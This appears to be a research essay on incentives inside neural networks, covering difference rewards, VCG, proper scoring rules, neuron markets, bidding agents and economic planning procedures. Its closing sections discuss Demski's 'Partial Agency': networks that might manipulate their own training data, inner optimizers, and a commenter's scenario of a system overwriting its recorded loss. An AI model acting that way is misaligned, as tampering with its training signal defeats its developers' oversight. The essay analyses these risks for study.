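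The benefit seems to come from sharing a code. In a smaller model, Yin and colleagues gave each module a different code by rotating a trained matrix differently for each one, which preserves the matrix's content. Perplexity was up to 13.3 higher than under their standard method. Even a random matrix worked better when all the modules shared it. Modules can therefore get some of the benefits of coordination without sharing a payoff.

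These studies found opposite trends as models grew. Yin and colleagues found that the gap between training with four modules and ordinary training narrowed from 11.2% at 340 million parameters to 6.1% at 2 billion. Wu and colleagues found a widening gap for language models with a local prediction loss at each layer. Perplexity was 1.20 times that of ordinary training at 7 million parameters and 1.51 times at 124 million. But their models also grew from two layers to twelve, so the larger ones had more separate losses. Yin and colleagues kept the number of modules fixed, and this difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

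Separate losses don't always conflict. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) reports experiments on artificial data with a known hierarchy, using a stack of modules that each recover one level. Blocking gradients between the modules didn't change how quickly the number of training examples needed grew as the task got harder. Each module's loss trained it to do a step that the whole task required.

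### Paying each part for the difference it makes

Researchers on multi-agent learning have looked for individual payoffs that can't conflict with the total. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed what are now called difference rewards, which use the same subtraction as the proposal from Demski's commenter:

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

Here z is all participants' actions together, G is the total the designer cares about, and "without i" means removing participant i's action or replacing it with a fixed default. Participant i can't affect the second term, so any change in i's action changes D_i and G by the same amount.

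*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* includes an example in which 168 simulated agents choose which night to go to a bar. A smaller version with made-up numbers shows why the choice of payoff matters. Suppose n guests produce a total enjoyment of n × (10 − n). Five guests produce 25 and six produce 24, so the sixth guest should stay home. If the guests split the total equally, the sixth comes, because coming gives 4 and staying home gives nothing. Under the difference reward, the sixth guest would get 24 − 25 = −1 for coming, and so would stay home.

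In the three-bit network, G is minus the final loss. If the first layer passes on nothing, the next layer's best output is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25. The first layer's difference reward is therefore 0.25 for passing on A and B, and 0.01 for passing on C and one other bit. This reverses the local readout's ranking.

Giving every component the whole total also prevents conflict, but it brings back the noise of a shared score. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that it can be impossible to tell from a shared reward which agent contributed. In the proof, two agents each flip a fair coin. One system uses only the first agent's result and the other uses only the second's. The rewards have the same distribution in both systems, so nobody could tell from the rewards alone which agent's result was used.

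Subtracting the total without i removes much of this noise, but it can't remove all of it for every component. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a system generally can't keep every payoff aligned with the total while also making each payoff depend only on its own component's action. Difference rewards also don't solve the coordination problem. In the example with two codes, a layer that switched alone from X to Y would still receive a lower payoff.

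*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to teams of language-model agents. Each worker agent's credit is the team's reward minus the reward with that worker masked out. The planner that directs the workers gets credit in proportion to their average score, with negative scores counted as zero. A harmful worker therefore doesn't reduce the planner's credit, and that credit lacks the guarantee that a true difference reward provides.

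When a component learns by backpropagation, replacing the shared loss with a difference reward doesn't change its updates, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the component's weights and so has zero gradient with respect to them. The subtraction helps only when the trainer has to estimate contributions by trial and error, as with the broadcast rewards of Gupta and colleagues.

Economists use the same subtraction for a different purpose. Groves considered a firm whose head allocates resources using reports from its divisions. A division that keeps only its own profit may gain by sending a false report, because the report affects the head's decision. Groves proposed giving each division its own profit plus the profit the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. A division that harms the firm with a false report then also lowers its own payoff.

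The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each participant what the others could have received if that participant were absent. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (2012) explains that this leaves each participant with exactly their marginal contribution to the total. In a second-price auction, for example, if a bidder values the painting at $100 and the best rival values it at $80, the painting produces $100 of value with that bidder and $80 without. The $20 difference equals the honest bidder's gain in the earlier table.

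*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the VCG payment and the difference reward as "the same formula serving two purposes". The formula makes honest reporting the best strategy in VCG and reduces noise in multi-agent learning.

Groves's proof doesn't carry over directly to a network because it requires the divisions to affect one another only through the head's decision, and layers feed straight into one another. The head of a firm also has to rely on what the divisions report, but a trainer can do the calculation by running the network with and without a component and measuring both losses.

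## What a component could report truthfully or falsely

A trainer can read every weight and activation in the network, so a component can't have information hidden from the trainer, whereas one of Groves's divisions can have information hidden from the person in charge. But different components receive different information. In the three-bit network, for example, the next layer never receives the bit that the first layer leaves out. If a component has private information, that information is hidden only from other components, and the component's output is its message to them.

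It is hard to say what would make a hidden unit's output false, because a value such as 0.5 has no agreed meaning to check it against. By contrast, a bidder who values a painting at $100 but writes $70 has misreported that value, because everyone agrees on what $70 means. Forecasts are also easier to check, because the event eventually either happens or doesn't.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. A client offers to pay q dollars if it rains and 1 − q dollars if it stays dry, where q is the probability the forecaster announces. The forecaster's expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) dollars, which rises with q, so the forecaster does best by announcing 1 instead of 0.7.

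A logarithmic score works better. It gives the forecaster ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. (Both numbers are negative, so a real forecaster would want a flat fee as well.)

| Announced chance of rain | Average pay under the client's offer | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (the true belief) | $0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | $0.66 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | $0.70 | minus infinity |

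The average log score changes with the reported probability q at a rate of 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7, the actual belief. The same calculation works for any other belief. Economists call a payment scheme a proper scoring rule if reporting one's actual belief gives the highest average payment.

Most image classifiers train on a proper scoring rule, because cross-entropy is the log score with its sign reversed. If 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show cats, the expected loss on those pictures is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. The final output therefore has a standard of truth that the hidden layers lack, since no event determines whether a hidden unit should have output 0.5.

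A designer can attach a forecast to a hidden layer by adding a local readout. In the three-bit network, the readout's forecast from C matched the true chance exactly, because squared error is also a proper score, but the network still lost A or B. Myerson's distinction between honesty and obedience fits this case. The score made the forecast match the information the layer kept, but it didn't make the layer keep what the next layer needed.

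### Neurons as forecasters

Balduzzi (2014), in *Cortical prediction markets*, treated the units themselves as forecasters. The paper uses a simplified model of brain cells. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 (it "spikes") if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Its reward at any moment is

reward = utility × (weighted input − threshold) × output

The utility is a positive or negative number that depends on the situation. For neurons that control movement, it might be +1 after a good movement and −1 after a bad one. The last factor makes the product zero when the neuron doesn't spike. Strong connections use resources, so Balduzzi subtracts a penalty for large weights from the product and calls the result the neuron's score. Gradient ascent on the score sets the weights.

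Consider one input to such a neuron, with a penalty of half the square of its weight. Suppose that the input and the neuron spike together in half of all moments, and that the utility is +1 in 80% of those moments and −1 in the other 20%. Each unit of weight then adds 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 to the score on average, before the penalty. As long as the neuron keeps spiking at the same moments, a weight w contributes 0.3w − w²/2, which is 0.025 for a weight of 0.1, 0.045 for 0.3 and 0.025 for 0.5. The best weight is 0.3, which equals the expected utility.

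Balduzzi also describes the neuron as a small market. In a prediction market, a trader who thinks a candidate has a 70% chance of winning will pay up to 70 cents for a security that pays $1 if the candidate wins. In the neuron, each incoming connection (a synapse) is a trader, the spikes arriving along it are the securities, its weight is the quantity bought, and the cost of the weight is the amount spent. The neuron pools these purchases, and if the pool exceeds the threshold, it spikes and collects a payout that depends on the utility. Each synapse gets a share in proportion to what it put in. The synapse with a weight of 0.3 gains 0.3 in a good moment and loses 0.3 in a bad one, for an average payout of 0.09 at a cost of 0.045.

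The main theorem is that these scores are proper. This means a neuron's expected score is highest if its weights encode, for each input, how much utility to expect when that input and the neuron spike together.

The proof needs an assumption that Balduzzi calls "no nasty surprises". Raising a weight increases the reward when the neuron already spikes, but it can also make the neuron spike on new inputs, where the utility may be very low. Suppose that, counting only existing spikes, the reward seems to rise by 0.2 per unit of weight. The assumption then requires the new inputs to contribute an expected utility above −0.2. If they contribute −0.5, the gradient reverses and the weight falls until the neuron stops spiking on those inputs. The gradient then reverses again, and the weight keeps rising and falling indefinitely. Balduzzi suggests choosing a better-behaved utility or letting each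 neuron adjust its own cost.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because the neuron reports accurately only on inputs that its own weights selected. Its "report" has two parts: the set of inputs on which the best-scoring neuron spikes, which the proof treats as proper by construction, and the expected utility over that set. The report can therefore be accurate without showing what utility the neuron could have gained by spiking on other inputs. Balduzzi acknowledges that a neuron may never discover some very profitable inputs, and proves that the weights encode expected utility in the same way even when learning stops at a poor local optimum.

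### Estimating usefulness from feedback

Neurons in the middle of the network don't produce movements, so their utility has to be defined another way. Balduzzi builds on the theorem to define it. If neurons' incoming weights encode how useful each input is to them, then a neuron's outgoing weights show how useful its spikes are to the neurons that receive them. If a neuron spikes at the same time as two neurons it connects to, through weights of 0.5 and 0.3, its usefulness at that moment is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

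The neuron can't observe this number, because the utilities of its readers are private. This is the closest the model comes to private information in the economist's sense. Balduzzi gives each neuron feedback connections from its readers and uses the strength of that feedback as the neuron's utility. A corollary of the theorem gives the error in using feedback to estimate usefulness, which is small only when the neuron's own incoming signal closely tracks its readers' utilities.

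Balduzzi compares this to paying musicians for recorded sales. But the neuron also adjusts its feedback weights in the direction that raises its own score, somewhat as if the musician could edit the sales record. Large feedback weights are penalized, and they count only when a reader spikes, but a neuron with strong inputs can still record heavy use by readers that gain very little from it.

Two small simulations tested the scheme. In the tracking task, a network had to anticipate the path of a target moving along the edge of its visual field. The network had a 20 × 20 grid of sensory neurons, two intermediate layers of 100 neurons each, and a motor layer with eight groups of ten. In the centring task, a network with one intermediate layer had to move the centre of its retina toward an object. Only the motor neurons received rewards and punishments, and the intermediate layers learned from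 feedback. The table gives the number of correct actions per 1,000 time steps.

| Task | Learning in the motor layer only | Learning in the intermediate layers too |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 95% correct, 243 correct actions | 98% correct, 672 correct actions |
| Centring | 93% correct, 80 correct actions | 95% correct, 207 correct actions |

Accuracy improved only slightly, but the networks acted correctly more than two and a half times as often. The average feedback weights also closely matched the forward weights they were supposed to estimate. This is decent evidence that feedback helps, at least on easy tasks, but Balduzzi didn't run a comparison with an improper score, so it doesn't show that proper scoring helps. The simulations also departed from the theorem's cost functions by periodically setting a fixed number of the strongest weights to 1 and the rest to 0.

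### Faithful encoding without a speaker

In a footnote, Balduzzi remarks that the phrase "truthful reporting" is "not appropriate when referring to neurons", and uses "faithful encoding" instead.

A forecaster lies by announcing something other than what they believe. Balduzzi's neuron has only the weight, with no separate record of the expected utility that the weight could contradict, so it cannot lie in this way. If the weight is 0.5 where 0.3 would be right, that is an error, which further training should reduce.

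Whether a scoring rule is proper depends on which weight earns the highest expected score, and that weight is the same whether a forecaster or gradient ascent finds it. The cost term is also still needed, because without it the synapse in the example would earn 0.3w, and its weight would grow without limit and encode nothing. But a proper scoring rule for people removes a reason to lie, and nothing in the model suggests that the neuron had one. Whether the neuron could have a preference at all is a separate question.

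### The recoding problem

Whether a unit's output encodes its input faithfully depends on the code used to interpret it. In the two-unit chain, an input of 1 made both the hidden output and the final output 0.5. Doubling the hidden unit's weight and halving the output unit's weight, from 1 to 0.5, raises the hidden output for that input to 1 but leaves the final output unchanged for every input. If 0.5 was truthful, 1 is too, because the output unit's smaller weight exactly compensates for the larger hidden output.

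The same change is possible in ReLU networks, using any positive factor. In the three-bit network, the first layer could send the opposite of A. A next layer trained on A would then get every answer wrong, but one trained on the reversed bit would get them all right.

A component's output is true or false only relative to a reader. A thermometer that shows 20 may be right if read in Celsius and wrong if read in Fahrenheit. Auctions avoid this problem because the designer fixes what bids mean. The rules treat "$70" as seventy dollars, however often a bidder writes it. In a network, the reader is also being trained, and its weights adjust to whatever the sender produces.

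A workable definition of truthful and false reports holds the component that reads them fixed after training ends. In the induction example, if B followed A but the early head marked D, the later head would copy D, so it seems fair to call the mark false. But under a shared loss, the false mark would usually lower the early head's payoff along with every other component's, so it looks like a mistake, with no motive to explain.

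A shared loss can also favour an inaccurate message. Suppose the designer treats the chain's hidden output as an estimate of the target, which is 1, but the output unit's weight is stuck at 2. The loss is then lowest when the hidden output is 0.5. Similarly, a clerk might halve the figures because the manager always doubles them. Training selects outputs that work with the component that receives them, and these needn't be accurate by any other standard.

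The doubling trick doesn't work on Balduzzi's neurons because they can output only 0 or 1 and the cost term ties their weights to a scale, which the designer chose. With the paper's simplest settings, an expected utility of 0.3 produces a weight of 0.3 under the quadratic cost, about 0.5 under a logarithmic cost, and 0 under a third cost that pushes every weight to 0 or 1. All three weights count as faithful encodings, so a reader has to know which cost function produced a weight to interpret it as a forecast.

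The code can be held fixed in larger networks too. The language models of Yin and colleagues come close, since every module predicts words through a read-only copy of the same matrix. Each module therefore forecasts a real event, the next word, in a vocabulary it can't change. But only that forecast can be judged true or false, and the rest of the module's output is still in whatever code the components that read it have learned.

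### Units that compete for attention

Another approach is to give each unit its own payoff and ask whether pursuing it helps the network. *Giving Up Control* (2020), which treats neurons as reinforcement learners, points out that a shared reward isn't enough to make units compete. Several designs therefore use a unit's outgoing weights as its payoff, on the theory that later units give large weights to useful signals.

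In *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung (2020) rewards a hidden unit whenever its outgoing weights move away from zero. The reward is the weight times its latest change, so a weight of 0.5 that rises by 0.02 gives the unit a reward of 0.01. Chung proves that units trained this way approximately follow the gradient of the whole network's reward. The error grows with the square of the size of the outgoing weights, so the units with the largest weights, which appear most successful, can drift furthest from the network's goal. Chung recommends a penalty on large weights, which also makes units compete for a limited supply of weight.

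*Seeking Next Layer Neurons' Attention for Error-Backpropagation-Like Training* (Soltani Moakhar, Azizmalayeri and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each hidden neuron chooses a small change to its incoming weights to increase the attention it gets from the next layer, measured by the size of its outgoing weights. Each hidden neuron counts only the immediate effect of its change. The neurons in the last layer try to reduce the loss. As the permitted change shrinks toward zero, each neuron's best response approaches a rule called BackMAN, which sends signals backward much as backpropagation does, except that each neuron first rescales its signal. The two methods coincide if every scaling factor equals one, which the researchers acknowledge may be unrealistic.

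The proof assumes that a neuron's choice doesn't affect the signal it receives from the next layer, which is plausible when the layer has many neurons. BackMAN's accuracy was close to backpropagation's on handwritten digits (98.93% against 99.10%) but much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes (63.00% against 75.61%).

Both theorems describe how the units' weights change, not whether the units are truthful. A unit's only report is its signal. The recoding problem also affects the payoffs directly. When the hidden unit in the chain doubles its output and the output unit halves its weight, the hidden unit's "attention" falls from 1 to 0.5, although it contributes as much as before. This doesn't change the loss in an ordinary network, but it would halve the unit's payoff in a network that rewards attention.

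### Components that place bids

A bid avoids this ambiguity because the auction fixes its meaning. *Neuron as an Agent* (Ohsawa, Akuzawa and colleagues, 2018) has units buy one another's signals, and each unit maximises its profit, meaning reward minus cost. The paper shows that its auction leads the units to value one another by counterfactual return, the difference another unit makes to the result. Such a bid can truthfully report what a signal is worth to the buyer, but it doesn't show that the signal is accurate. The scheme was designed for agents with no trusted third party to share out the reward, whereas an ordinary network has a trainer who can do that.

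*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) proves the most about honest bidding. In its system, each agent can perform one operation, such as moving right or rotating an image. At every step, the agents bid in a second-price auction for the right to act. The winner acts, collects any reward, and then effectively sells the new situation to the winner of the next auction.

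Their first theorem establishes the strong form of incentive compatibility, in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy. It applies when an agent's value for winning equals the total reward from its action followed by the best later choices, and honest bidding then produces the best overall behaviour. But this assumes that those values are already known. Without that assumption, an agent's value for winning depends on what the next agents bid, so honest bidding is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each agent if the others are also honest.

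Linking the auctions also means that the amount a winner pays can differ from the amount the previous winner receives. If the two highest bids at some step are 0.8 and 0.3, the winner pays 0.3 but the previous winner receives 0.8. The winner could bid 5 and still pay only 0.3, and the agents before it would then compete to reach a situation worth far less than 5. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They prevent it by giving every agent a clone with the same operation. At the honest equilibrium, the clone's bid equals the winner's, so the amount paid equals the amount received.

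There can be dishonest equilibria too. If two agents value winning at 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0, the agent with the lower value wins and pays nothing, and the other could win only by paying 100. Neither gains by changing its bid. Clones make this less likely because they compete with the overbidder, but Chang and colleagues leave the learning dynamics of such societies open.

In an experiment with four actions worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, agents with clones learned to bid closer to those values than agents in first-price or second-price auctions without clones. In a longer task with a single reward at the end, the societies of agents without clones failed to find the best policy.

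Later market designs have moved away from bidders that optimise their bids. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) define agents as programs that each output an action and a bid. Training changes only the agents' wealth, which limits how much they can bid. They prove that such a market can reproduce the calculation of any fully connected ReLU network. The proof gives wealth only to the agents whose operations match the network's layers, so the weights must already have been chosen outside the market. The proof doesn't address whether the bids are honest, and the paper leaves conditions for convergence and optimality to future work.

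In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), the bidders are language models with different instructions, and their bids never change. The system sets a newcomer's bid slightly above the highest rival bid at the first step where the newcomer is eligible to act, which guarantees it one turn. Each winner pays its full bid to the previous winner, and agents whose wealth falls below zero leave the population. A newcomer that starts with a wealth of 1, bids 0.41 and earns 0.30 each time it acts will be bankrupt after ten turns. But an agent that bids 0.41 and earns 0.80 makes a large profit from its low bid until a newcomer outbids it. The population can therefore remove agents that bid too much without making truthful bidding the best strategy for any agent.

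On a set of mathematics problems, a population of restricted agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0% accuracy in the best run, but averaged only 43.9% across runs. An unrestricted model of the same type scored 51.9%. Qi and colleagues found that changing the rewards or charging agents more rent lowered performance, so the economic rules seem to matter even though the bids aren't reports of anything an agent has estimated.

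None of these results implies that the hidden units of an ordinary network report truthfully. Such a network has no channel for bids, and adding one would achieve little unless the bids determined which units acted and what payoffs they received. Chang and colleagues make the related point that, under backpropagation, all the weights belong to one optimisation problem and have no local problems of their own. Their bidders do have local problems, but each bidder computes its bids with a neural network. The theorem covers the bids that network outputs, while the layers inside it learn from a single objective, as in any other network.

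## Components that ignore later effects

Honest bidding became harder to guarantee once Chang and colleagues linked their auctions into a chain. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s with procedures that reach a decision in many small steps. Some avoided it by assuming that people care only about the current step. Gradient descent also works in small steps, so this work is a natural place to look for a theory of incentives under gradient descent.

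### Deciding on a park in small steps

Suppose the residents of a town have to decide how large a park to build. The planner starts with no park and keeps asking everyone how much money they would give up for a slightly larger one. The planner enlarges the park as long as the answers add up to more than the extra cost, and stops when the two are equal. Residents pay their stated value for each enlargement and get back a share of any surplus. According to *Locally Strategy Proof Planning Procedures as Algorithms and Game Forms* (Sato, 2009), Edmond Malinvaud and, independently, Jacques Drèze and Dominique de la Vallée Poussin presented procedures of this kind at a 1969 meeting in Brussels. Economists call this the MDP procedure, after their initials.

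The planner asks residents only about the next small change to the park, much as gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so nobody has to describe how they would feel about every possible park. But residents have a reason to understate how much they value the change, because they would pay less for the same growth.

Hurwicz and others had shown that no procedure can make honesty a dominant strategy over its whole course and also guarantee an efficient result. Laffont and Maskin (1983), in *A Characterization of Strongly Locally Incentive Compatible Planning Procedures with Public Goods*, therefore asked for less. They assumed that consumers are myopic, meaning that each one maximises the rate at which their utility is rising at that instant and ignores everything afterwards. A procedure is strongly locally incentive compatible if honest reporting is a dominant strategy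 for every such consumer at every instant:

v × growth(v, others) + transfer(v, others) ≥ v × growth(r, others) + transfer(r, others)

Here v is the consumer's true value for a little more of the public good, minus their fixed share of its cost, and r is any false report. "Growth" is the rate at which the public good increases. "Transfer" is the rate at which the consumer receives money, separate from that fixed share, and it is negative when they pay.

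In a two-person version, the park grows at a rate equal to the sum of the two reports, and person 1 receives −r₁²/2 + r₂²/2. Person 2 receives the same amount with the sign reversed, so the transfers balance. Suppose the true values are 2 for person 1 and −1 for person 2, who would rather not have the park. If person 2 is honest, person 1 faces these options:

| Person 1's report | Growth | Transfer to person 1 | Person 1's rate of gain |
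|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (the true value) | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | −4 | 0 |

Person 2 also gains at a rate of 0.5, because the transfer of 1.5 more than makes up for a loss of 1.

Person 1 would do best by reporting honestly, whatever person 2 reported. Raising the report slightly increases growth by the same amount, which is worth v₁ per unit to person 1 and costs r₁ per unit in transfers. The benefit and the cost are equal only when r₁ = v₁, and person 2's report affects neither. The synapse in Balduzzi's neuron had the same kind of penalty, half the square of its weight, and its best weight equalled the expected utility for the same reason.

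Laffont and Maskin prove that in every smooth procedure with this property, a consumer pays for each extra bit of growth that their report causes, at the value they reported, and anything else they receive depends only on the other reports. Many procedures satisfy this rule. Growth could equal the sum of the cubes of the two reports, for example, as long as the transfers changed to match.

### How honesty breaks down

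The guarantee covers only people who act alone. If the two residents agree to overstate their values by 1 each, reporting 3 and 0, the park grows at a rate of 3 and person 1 pays person 2 at a rate of 4.5. Both then gain at a rate of 1.5, three times what they gained by reporting honestly. The transfers between them cancel, so their joint gain is proportional to growth, and they could raise it further by exaggerating more.

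Laffont and Maskin prove that coalitions can manipulate any sufficiently smooth procedure whose resting points are all efficient. *Dynamic Public-Goods Provision with Coalitional Manipulation* (Chakravorti, 1995) confirms that such procedures are generally open to manipulation by people who talk beforehand. It also offers one that still reaches efficiency in an equilibrium that no coalition can credibly upset, though this is a weaker guarantee than making honesty a dominant strategy.

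An analyst can treat two attention heads that act together as either a coalition or a single component. The choice makes little difference under a shared loss, because neither head could gain at the expense of the rest of the network.

The original MDP procedure also fails with three or more people. Suppose the true values are 2, −1 and 2, growth equals the sum of the reports, and everyone gets a third of the surplus. With honest reports, the park grows at a rate of 3 and the surplus is 3 × 3 = 9, so each person gains at a rate of 3. If the first person reports 1 instead, growth falls to 2 and the surplus to 4. But that person now pays 1 per unit for something worth 2, gaining at a rate of 2, and also gets a third of the surplus, for a total of about 3.33.

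Laffont and Maskin show that giving everyone a share of one half is the only way to remove this temptation, and such shares add up to one only when there are two people. Other procedures can handle larger groups. In one that Fujigaki and Sato proposed in 1981, growth for three people equals the square of the summed reports, keeping the sum's sign. The first person then gets 9 by reporting honestly and about 6.67 by reporting 1.

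As Laffont and Maskin recount, John Roberts proved in 1979 that the MDP procedure still reaches an efficient allocation, only more slowly, when people lie by playing their best replies at each instant. If all three people in the example do this, each understates by 0.5 and the park grows at 1.5 instead of 3.

### What happens when people look ahead

Even the two-person rule fails once people care about later steps. Suppose person 1's value starts at 2 and falls by 1 for every unit of park already built, while person 2 always loses 1 per unit. The efficient size is one unit, where the two values cancel. Building it creates a total gain of 0.5, which the two people split equally if both are honest throughout.

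If person 1 is patient, they can get more by understating just enough to slow the park down. The table is for the case where person 2 stays honest, the procedure has as long as it needs, and waiting has no downside.

| Growth compared with honest reporting | Person 1's opening report | Person 1's opening rate of gain | Person 1's total gain | Person 2's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
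| Half speed | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| One-tenth speed | 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

The park ends up the same size in every row. Expanding it slowly saves money because part of the transfer rises with the square of the speed, so taking twice as long halves that part of the bill. A person who considered only the initial rate of gain would never expand slowly.

*Strategic Behavior in Decentralized Planning Procedures* (Laroque and Champsaur, 1982) proves a much more general result, assuming that everyone considers the effects of their answers over a fixed period. When the period is long, every Nash equilibrium is close to a competitive market outcome or, if there are public goods, to a Lindahl equilibrium, in which people pay personal prices equal to their own marginal values. In the park example, a Lindahl equilibrium would give person 1 the whole gain of 0.5, and successive rows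 of the table approach that division.

The result is therefore still nearly efficient, but the planner loses almost all influence over who gets the gains. If reports were honest, the planner could influence who gets them by choosing how to share the surplus.

Laroque and Rochet (1983), in *Myopic Versus Intertemporal Manipulation in Decentralized Planning Procedures*, prove that with an unlimited horizon, an equilibrium exists in exchange economies only if the starting allocation is efficient. The table suggests why, since a person 1 who could wait forever would always do better by going a little slower.

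Later economists tried to design procedures for people who look ahead. *Nonmyopic strategic behavior in the MDP planning procedure* (Truchon, 1984) treats each person's payoff as their utility at the final allocation, and Sato notes that its model adds a threshold to the procedure. Chakravorti's coalition-resistant procedure builds on Truchon's. Sato also describes a compromise in which people look ahead only to the planner's next revision. Sincere reporting is again a best reply, but a sincere report now states the value a person expects to have at that revision.

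### Where the comparison with gradients fails

Laffont and Maskin describe the instantaneous payoff as the gradient of the utility function. Training is similar in that a component changes in whatever direction helps at the current point. But these procedures use transfers to encourage residents to report truthfully, because the planner can't see what a larger park is worth to them. A trainer doesn't need such reports, since every slope can be computed directly. The residents also want different things, whereas the components of an ordinary network are trained on the same loss.

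Residents and weights are also short-sighted for different reasons. Residents could look ahead, so their myopia is an assumption. Sato lists several ways economists have defended it: people may treat every step as possibly the last, think themselves too unimportant to influence others, or know too little to predict them. The assumption needs no such defence for a weight, because a weight's update contains the slope of the loss at the current weights and no term for how this update will alter later ones. Unlike person 1, who held back the park, a weight can't hold back now to receive better updates later.

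Most importantly, residents who ignore the future ignore later steps of the procedure. The corresponding steps in a network are later updates, not later layers. Backpropagation takes full account of the later layers, and "later" can mean other things as well:

| Where the later effect occurs | Does the ordinary gradient include it? |
|---|---|
| In later layers | Yes |
| In predictions of later words in the same text | Yes, if those predictions use the component's output |
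| In which training examples arrive later, or how hard they are | No |
| In later updates to the weights | No |

Gradient descent ordinarily adjusts a component according to its effects on later steps of the same computation, but not its effects on later training. An engineer can make the updates ignore some effects within the computation too by blocking gradients, as Wang and colleagues did at the edges of their modules.

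### Ignoring a channel on purpose

A stop-gradient can also give the designer a better result. The far-sighted seller in the two-unit chain held the hidden output at 0.5 to keep its price up. With a stop-gradient on the price, the seller treats the price as fixed, so the output rises to 1, where the network is exactly right and the seller earns nothing. Training therefore follows the slope of the seller's earnings at a fixed price, but doesn't maximise those earnings.

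Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, treats this as an example of something general. Write a player's payoff as f(x, y), where x is the player's strategy acting directly and y is the same strategy acting through other people's expectations of it. Training with a stop-gradient on y settles at a strategy x* for which

f(x*, x*) ≥ f(x, x*) for every alternative x.

The condition can hold even when changing both arguments together would be better. Nash equilibrium has the same limitation. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver known for going straight can make others swerve, but a calculation that takes the others' behaviour as given leaves out this advantage. Demski uses "partial agency" to mean optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others.

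Forecasting shows why a designer might want a component to ignore the later effects of its output. A forecaster can improve their score by making the forecast more accurate or by influencing the event to match it, and proper scoring rules don't prevent the second. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects an average log score of −0.61 from reporting that belief honestly. If they could guarantee rain, they could announce 1 and raise the score to 0, and the forecast would still be honest.

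Local incentive compatibility is useful for forecasters because a forecaster who takes the chance of rain as given has no reason to tamper with it. Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, tends to produce such forecasters without anyone designing for it.

### Whether a manipulative pattern can "make rent"

Demski imagines a network that can influence its own training data, for instance because engineers use its early answers to choose later examples. A slightly worse answer to one question might then make a later question much easier. If so, a pattern of weights that gave the worse answer would lower the network's total loss. The question is whether gradient descent would strengthen that pattern.

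The update after the first question weakens the manipulative pattern because the answer was worse. The update after the easy question strengthens whatever produced the good answer, which may be a different pattern. Demski calls these other patterns parasites, since they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it. Parasites harmed Holland's classifier systems, but here they protect the designer.

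Suppose the manipulation loses 0.1 on the first question and gains 1.0 on the second, and that 20 patterns, including the manipulative one, share the gain equally. Each receives 0.05, so the manipulative pattern ends up at 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 and each of the other 19 at +0.05. The network would gain 0.9 overall, but the manipulative pattern would shrink because it doesn't "make rent", in Demski's phrase. If only five patterns shared the gain, it would receive 0.2 and grow.

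The equal split is a simplification, because gradients don't divide a fixed sum. A manipulative pattern that didn't help answer the second question would gain nothing from it and lose the full 0.1. Sharing matters only if the same weights both set up the easy question and help answer it, which Demski thinks could happen by chance but would be fragile.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards for its actions, can instead credit an action with the rewards that follow it. The manipulation then receives a total reward of −0.1 + 1.0 = 0.9, so training strengthens it. Demski considers this the main difference between the two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning also has a limited horizon, though, because it usually divides experience into episodes or gives distant rewards less weight.

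The argument describes a coordination failure that the designer welcomes. In the example with codes X and Y, components couldn't reach a better joint solution because none of them gained by changing alone. Here the better joint solution is to tamper with the data, and components face the same obstacle. Demski thinks it is a little true, but probably not most useful, to describe such a network as many full agents keeping one another in check.

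Demski makes an exception for an inner optimizer, a component that searches for outputs that serve some goal. Such a component might carry out the manipulation and also be the only part able to exploit it, since the other patterns would lack the information needed. The gain would then go to one recipient instead of 20, and the component would come out 0.9 ahead. The rent argument therefore protects the designer only while the weights that lose from the manipulation are different from the weights that gain from it.

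An inner optimizer need not look ahead or manipulate anything. Demski points out that its goals could concern only the present question and still be quite unlike the designer's.

### Objections to the argument

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai accepted that training on separate questions discourages a network from manipulating future questions, but argued that it doesn't stop the network from manipulating the current one. An inner optimizer that cared about the recorded loss could produce an output that exploited a flaw in the computer and overwrote the loss or the correct answer. Such an optimizer would be entirely short-sighted but would still change the world to fit its forecast. Another commenter would be very surprised to see this, because inner optimizers will probably have simpler goals that don't require a model of the computer's memory. Demski conceded that myopia is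 the weaker condition, but said it still achieves much of what is needed.

Another comment describes how the problem might arise after training. A system that aims at accurate answers might learn that accuracy always coincides with certain values in memory, and its goal might then drift from accurate answers to those values. Nobody offered evidence for this, but the drift would not require a training signal that rewards tampering.

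In another exchange, a commenter attributed the short-sightedness of training mainly to the assumption that examples are independent, which rules out any effect of one answer on the next question. Demski replied that the argument holds without that assumption and gave the example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those that have predicted well.

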